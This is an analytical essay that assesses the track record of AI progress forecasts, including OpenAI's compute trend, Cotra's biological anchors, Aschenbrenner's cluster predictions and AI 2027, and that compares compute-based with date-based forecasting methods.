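OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI cautioned against being confident that the trend would stop in the short term, but added that nobody could tell from past growth how long it would last.

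The trend broke almost immediately. OpenAI's figures imply that AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, took about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3 came out 31 months later. By then the record should have grown by a factor of

2^(31 / 3.4) ≈ 560,

but GPT-3 took only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If the trend had lasted until GPT-4, that model would have needed more than 4,000 times the compute that outsiders think it used.

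Growth was still very fast by ordinary standards. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, doubling about every 5.6 months. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. OpenAI had fitted its line to years when researchers went from training on a handful of chips to hundreds or more, and further steps of that size cost far more.

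Within two months, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that growth at this rate would soon become unaffordable. In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University argued at greater length that the 3.4-month trend was unsustainable because of cost, chip supply and engineering difficulty, and they expected the field to depend more on better algorithms. They were right about that trend, although it had already ended. Compute still continued to drive progress, and later in 2022 OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 65 times GPT-3's compute.

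OpenAI's predictions were more accurate about ability than about compute. It said that if compute kept growing at the same pace, it would be worth preparing for systems far beyond those of 2018. Such systems arrived even though compute grew much more slowly than that. But the amount of compute could not be used to predict what they would do. AlphaGo Zero, which played Go, and GPT-3, which wrote essays, took similar amounts to train.

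### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, produced the most influential compute-based forecast in 2020. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains, she estimated how much computation a human brain does, then how much compute developers would need to train a neural network that did as much. She reduced that amount each year to allow for better algorithms, and estimated the year when somebody could afford it. Because nobody knows the right comparison with the brain, she averaged several. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives her median date as 2050.

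Her spending assumptions have held up well. At a time when GPT-3 had cost perhaps a few million dollars to train, she expected the most expensive training run in 2025 to cost about $1 billion. GPT-4.5 cost about $390 million under Epoch AI's assumptions, so she was within a factor of three after costs rose roughly a hundredfold.

Cotra's forecast was much further off on algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that she assumed efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI estimates that it actually improved by 200% a year, a tripling. Over six years, her rate gives a fivefold gain and Epoch AI's gives a 729-fold gain. She started from a single study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to about 2.5 years because researchers can't directly optimise for a transformative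 system that doesn't exist yet. She wrote that she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of her model.

A rough calculation shows how much each error mattered. Suppose AGI needed 10¹² times as much effective compute as developers had in 2020, which is about the distance Astral Codex Ten describes. Cotra's long-run assumptions were that spending would double every two years and that both compute per dollar and algorithmic efficiency would double every 2.5 years. Together these give growth of

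1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32 ≈ 2.5 times a year,

so the trillionfold increase takes about 31 years and arrives around 2051. With the algorithmic rate corrected to threefold, it takes 16 years. With only the growth of physical compute corrected, from 1.9-fold to Epoch AI's 3.6-fold, it takes 18. With both corrected it takes 12 years and arrives around 2032.

Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error in Cotra's forecast to her rate of algorithmic progress. The calculation only partly supports this, because correcting her compute growth helps almost as much. The blog says she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but at that rate the trillionfold increase would arrive around 2042, which doesn't match her median. Her estimate of the cost of a training run in 2025 was close, but she expected spending to grow much more slowly after that.

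In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her forecast earlier, to a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main reason was that AI might transform the world once it could automate AI research, which would be easier than automating all of science. A reader spotted the biggest error within two years of the original forecast, asking in a comment on the update whether she still used the 2.5-year doubling time, since newer data suggested one year.

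Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected to the whole method because he thought brain computation was the wrong place to start and some new approach would make the calculation irrelevant. He also argued that her date was too late, because if deep learning wasn't going to succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something else first. His view of the date looks better than hers so far, but his reason for it has less support. Progress has come mostly from enlarging and refining deep learning, and even reasoning models, the nearest thing to a new approach, are still transformers.

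People disagree about whether a forecasting method deserves credit when its errors can be fixed. When John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into a later model of the same type, by Tom Davidson, its AGI date moved from 2043 to 2030. A contributor to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* thinks such estimates may be useful in private, but that nobody should publish one that needs so many caveats. That seems too strict, since publishing the estimate let readers find the bad number. But Cotra gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect, so she should have allowed for much more uncertainty about each growth rate.

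### Aschenbrenner's clusters

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the largest training cluster around 2026 would have about a million H100-equivalents and use 1 gigawatt of power. He was right about both figures two years ahead. Amazon's New Carlisle site passed a gigawatt in March 2026, and Epoch AI's November estimates for Colossus 2 range from 1.1 million H100-equivalents to the 1.5 million on its dashboard.

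He also expected about $500 billion of worldwide AI investment in 2026. JPMorgan's figure for AI infrastructure was $900 billion, so his forecast was too low, though the two totals may not cover the same things.

He forecast 10 million H100-equivalents and 10 gigawatts for around 2028. Epoch AI expects the largest site by power to have 2.3 gigawatts by spring 2028, and the site with the most computing power to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents. Companies could still reach 10 million by the end of 2028 with better chips or by training one model across several sites, but 10 gigawatts at one site looks very unlikely.

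Aschenbrenner thought models could plausibly do the job of an AI researcher by 2027. In August 2026, by Anthropic's own rating, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development under human supervision. That makes his date look less strange than it did in 2024, but it is too early to call his forecast correct.

### AI 2027's chips and its calendar

*AI 2027* is the best case for separating the two questions, because it came with a detailed compute forecast and its authors later graded their predictions about ability. The table compares Dean's April 2025 compute forecast with estimates mostly from Epoch AI.

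| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 18 million | About 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| Growth of the world stock | 2.25-fold a year | About threefold in 2025 |
| Leading company's compute, around the end of 2025 | 1.6 million | 1.74 million (OpenAI) |
| Growth of the leading company's compute | 3.4-fold a year | 4.5-fold in 2025 |
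| xAI's compute | 1.3 million added during 2025 | 0.6 million in total at the end of 2025 |
| Leading company's largest training run by mid-2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | About 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP (OpenAI's GPT-4.5) |

Dean's forecasts were close for the world total and the leading company, and if anything too low for growth. The comparison depends somewhat on who is counting and when. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* first reported a world total of more than 15 million in January 2026, and Epoch AI put it at roughly 20 million in May.

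Dean predicted the number of chips accurately. His largest error was overestimating how much of their compute would go into a single model. He expected the leading company to use about 40% of its compute for training runs, which would have allowed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP by May 2025. GPT-4.5 used about a fifth of that many FLOP, and GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. In 2024, OpenAI spent about 7% of its compute budget on the final training runs of models it released.

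AI ability grew more slowly in 2025 than the AI 2027 scenario required. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the scenario authors' own assessment, puts progress at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, with a median of 84%, but the authors consider this a worse indicator. At 65% of the original pace, the scenario's rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the authors move that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

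Compute grew faster than forecast, while ability grew more slowly. This counts against the assumption that an accurate chip count leads to an accurate forecast of ability. But this is only one year of evidence, and the ability forecast was based on judgement as well as compute. The smaller training runs may also explain part of the shortfall in ability.

One of the AI Futures Project's misses looks less bad in retrospect. The group had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 and was surprised by the slow progress. The best models got about 75% that August. In February 2026, an OpenAI audit of 138 difficult problems found that at least 59% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, so a model that solved every problem honestly might have scored only 84%.

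Dean's boldest claims in the scenario are that AI will make research four times as fast in the first quarter of 2027 and ten times as fast in the second. METR's findings from a visit to Anthropic in autumn 2026 implied that AI was making progress about 1.6 times as fast. That speedup would have to more than double within months to reach the first of these figures.

### Walls that weren't there

People who judge progress by product launches declared a slowdown twice in 2025. When GPT-4.5 came out in February, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called it a "nothing burger". Many users couldn't see what they were getting for its high price.

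GPT-5 got a worse reception that August because people had expected more of it. Sam Altman had compared using it to talking with a PhD-level expert. On the first day, the software that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model malfunctioned, so some users got poor answers to hard questions. Others missed GPT-4o's friendlier manner, and OpenAI brought that model back for subscribers within days. Less than a week after the launch, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this.

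AI models improved after GPT-5. The record ECI score rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later. The time horizon METR measured rose from about three and a half hours for GPT-5 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview the following spring. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) finds that progress in AI capabilities had sped up, largely because of reasoning models.

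In each case, the critics mistakenly turned an accurate opinion of one product into a forecast for the whole field. GPT-4.5 was a disappointing product for such a large training run. GPT-5 was only a modest step beyond o3, the reasoning model OpenAI had released four months earlier. Many people compared GPT-5's improvement with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but OpenAI had already released much of the improvement since GPT-4 under other names.

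Even a careful checklist could mislead. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* listed as one sign of fast progress a larger model that improved impressively on many fronts at once, preferably before the end of 2025. GPT-4.5 was larger but disappointing, and GPT-5 was impressive on many fronts but probably not larger. A reader who applied this test strictly in December 2025 would have leaned towards the slow scenario, a few months before Mythos. Another indicator on the list, continued rapid growth in capital spending, suggested fast progress.

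Optimists have misread launches too. OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024 with a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems on which earlier models had scored about 2%. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes the excitement that followed, and lists as one possible sign of slow progress that o3's results might look less impressive once details emerged. They did look somewhat less impressive the next April, when OpenAI released a version of o3 that scored about 10% on Epoch AI's own test. OpenAI had used a different version of the model and more computing time for the preview. The public didn't get a model that scored about 25% until GPT-5, so anyone who took the preview at face value was about eight months early.

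### Panels and crowds

Some forecasters weigh every indicator together. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that included superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and AI specialists. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind performed at gold-medal level in July 2025.

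Across this question and three benchmarks, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, compared with 24.6% for the specialists. The tournament's forecasts of spending on the largest training runs were also far too low. Spending is an important input to AI abilities, and we can't tell how well these forecasters would have predicted those abilities with the right spending figures.

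The institute's more recent expert panel is also cautious. In spring 2026 its median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it came by then, a median date of 2050, compared with 2047 for the superforecasters. These dates aren't directly comparable with most others because the institute used a demanding definition, under which AI must beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

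On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system was about 50 years away in 2020. It had moved to about 2031 by early 2025 and was October 2032 in July 2026. The median doesn't include forecasters' reasons, so it can't be used to attribute the change to data centres, launches or anything else. But the size of the change suggests that forecasters didn't weigh the evidence well in 2020. If they had, later news should have been about as likely to make the date later as earlier, and a shift of nearly 40 years in five years would have been very surprising.

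### Compute or the calendar

A forecaster could also ignore every input and extend a line through the dates. It is surprisingly hard to show that counting compute does better. Suppose ability depends on training compute C, and compute grows at a steady rate g:

ability = a + b × ln C, and ln C = c + g × t.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

ability = (a + bc) + bg × t,

which is a straight line in time t. As long as compute keeps growing steadily, the two methods make the same forecast, even if compute does all the work.

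On the ECI, forecasts based on launches and on compute can be very close. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the record rose by 24 points in 29 months, or 9.9 points a year. At that rate, it would reach about 161 in September 2026. A compute forecast that assumes fivefold growth a year and a gain of 15 points for each tenfold increase implies 10.5 points a year, and also gives about 161. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, so both forecasts would have been about five points too low. The compute forecast also benefits from hindsight, because researchers estimated the 15 points from data that include recent models.

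In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI tested how well training compute predicts performance. He used the results of smaller models to predict those of larger ones, across eleven families of language models whose training compute spanned a factor of 100,000. When forecasting across a tenfold increase in compute, the mean error was 6 percentage points for the average score on a set of difficult tasks and 18 points for individual tasks. Compute therefore predicts broad ability decently but particular skills poorly. His headline results don't compare compute with release dates, so they don't show whether release dates would have predicted performance as well.

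Govind Pimpale and colleagues came closer to comparing the two indicators directly in February 2025. They tested six forecasting methods on 38 past models, some starting from compute and others from release dates. For frontier models, they chose a method that used release date to predict a general ability score, then used that score to predict benchmark results. It predicted that the best AI agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026. The best published score at the time was about 81%. That was a reasonable forecast using only dates and earlier results, and it was closer than *AI 2027*'s forecast of 85% for mid-2025.

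Forecasts that extend a past trend over time can be badly wrong when the pace changes. In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had a horizon of about an hour, so the trend implied about four hours by spring 2026, but Mythos Preview reached at least 16. A forecast based on compute alone would have been even lower. At fivefold growth a year, training compute would have increased about 6.5-fold in those 14 months. Whitfill and colleagues found that ten times the compute made horizons about 2.8 times longer within a model family, so the extra compute would have given only about 2.3 hours. The rest had to come from better methods, which are reflected in the time-horizon trend but not in chip counts.

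Models that depart from the usual growth in compute are the most useful for separating the effect of compute from that of release date. The Llama 3.1 models came out together, and those trained with more compute did better, so compute clearly matters when the release date is the same. But DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 each beat an older model that had probably used more compute, so later models can do better even with smaller training runs. Forecasters would do best to use both compute and release date, and to rely less on release date whenever compute growth speeds up or slows down.

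### The record so far

| Forecast | Date | Indicator | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2018 | Training compute | A 3.4-month doubling could well continue in the short term | Wrong on compute; ability still advanced greatly |
| Cotra | 2020 | Compute and algorithms | Transformative AI around 2050 | Close on the cost of a run in 2025, far too low on algorithms; date pending but looks late |
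| Lohn and Musser | 2022 | Training compute | The 3.4-month doubling can't last | Right, but compute still grew fivefold a year |
| Forecasting Research Institute's tournament | 2022 | Expert judgement | 2.3% to 8.6% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | Models reached gold standard in July 2025 |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Clusters and investment | A 1-gigawatt cluster in 2026; AI researchers by 2027 | Right on power; ability pending |
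| Enthusiasts for o3 | December 2024 | Launch | A leap in ability had arrived | About eight months early on FrontierMath |
| Critics of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 | 2025 | Launch | Progress was stalling | Wrong; the record ECI score rose 16 points in 13 months |
| Pimpale and colleagues | February 2025 | Release dates | 87% on SWE-bench Verified by early 2026 | About 81% |
| METR's trend | March 2025 | Release dates | Implied a four-hour horizon by spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
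| Dean | April 2025 | Chips | World compute up 2.25-fold a year, the leader's 3.4-fold | About threefold and 4.5-fold in 2025 |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Compute and judgement | A detailed timetable of abilities | 58% to 66% of the predicted pace in 2025 |

The infrastructure forecasts look better in this table partly because some were easier. Dean's first figures came due after eight months, when companies had already ordered many of the chips, and Aschenbrenner's came due after two years. Cotra was forecasting 30 years ahead. Epoch AI also found in June 2026 that hyperscaler spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with its earlier projection. These results support using infrastructure to predict compute a year or two ahead, but there is much less evidence that it predicts AI ability.

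The eleven forecasts also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because the forecasters read and reused one another's work. Dean took his rate of chip improvement from Epoch AI, and Davidson built on Cotra. Nearly all the forecasts cover a single boom in which spending, chips, revenue and test scores rose together, so almost anyone who expected all of them to rise did well. None of the forecasts shows how an indicator performs when investment falls for several years.

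Hindsight also affects which cases people choose. They remember Aschenbrenner's table because the gigawatt sites appeared, and the complaints about GPT-5 because they later looked wrong. Nobody has kept a full list of the analysts who expected data-centre spending to collapse in 2024 or the start-ups that promised AGI by 2025. Even a famous forecast can look good or bad depending on which of its predictions is checked. Cotra did well on the cost of a training run but badly on her date.

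Forecasts whose outcomes aren't known yet avoid some of these problems, because nobody can select them for their results. Dean expects 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2027, and the same scenario predicts AI systems far better than any human researcher by then. Epoch AI measured 2.6-fold growth in the year to November 2026. At that rate, the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 would grow to about 135 million by the end of 2027. If the chip forecast is accurate but AI systems haven't reached that level, this will show much more clearly than any example in the table that an accurate input forecast can fail to predict ability.
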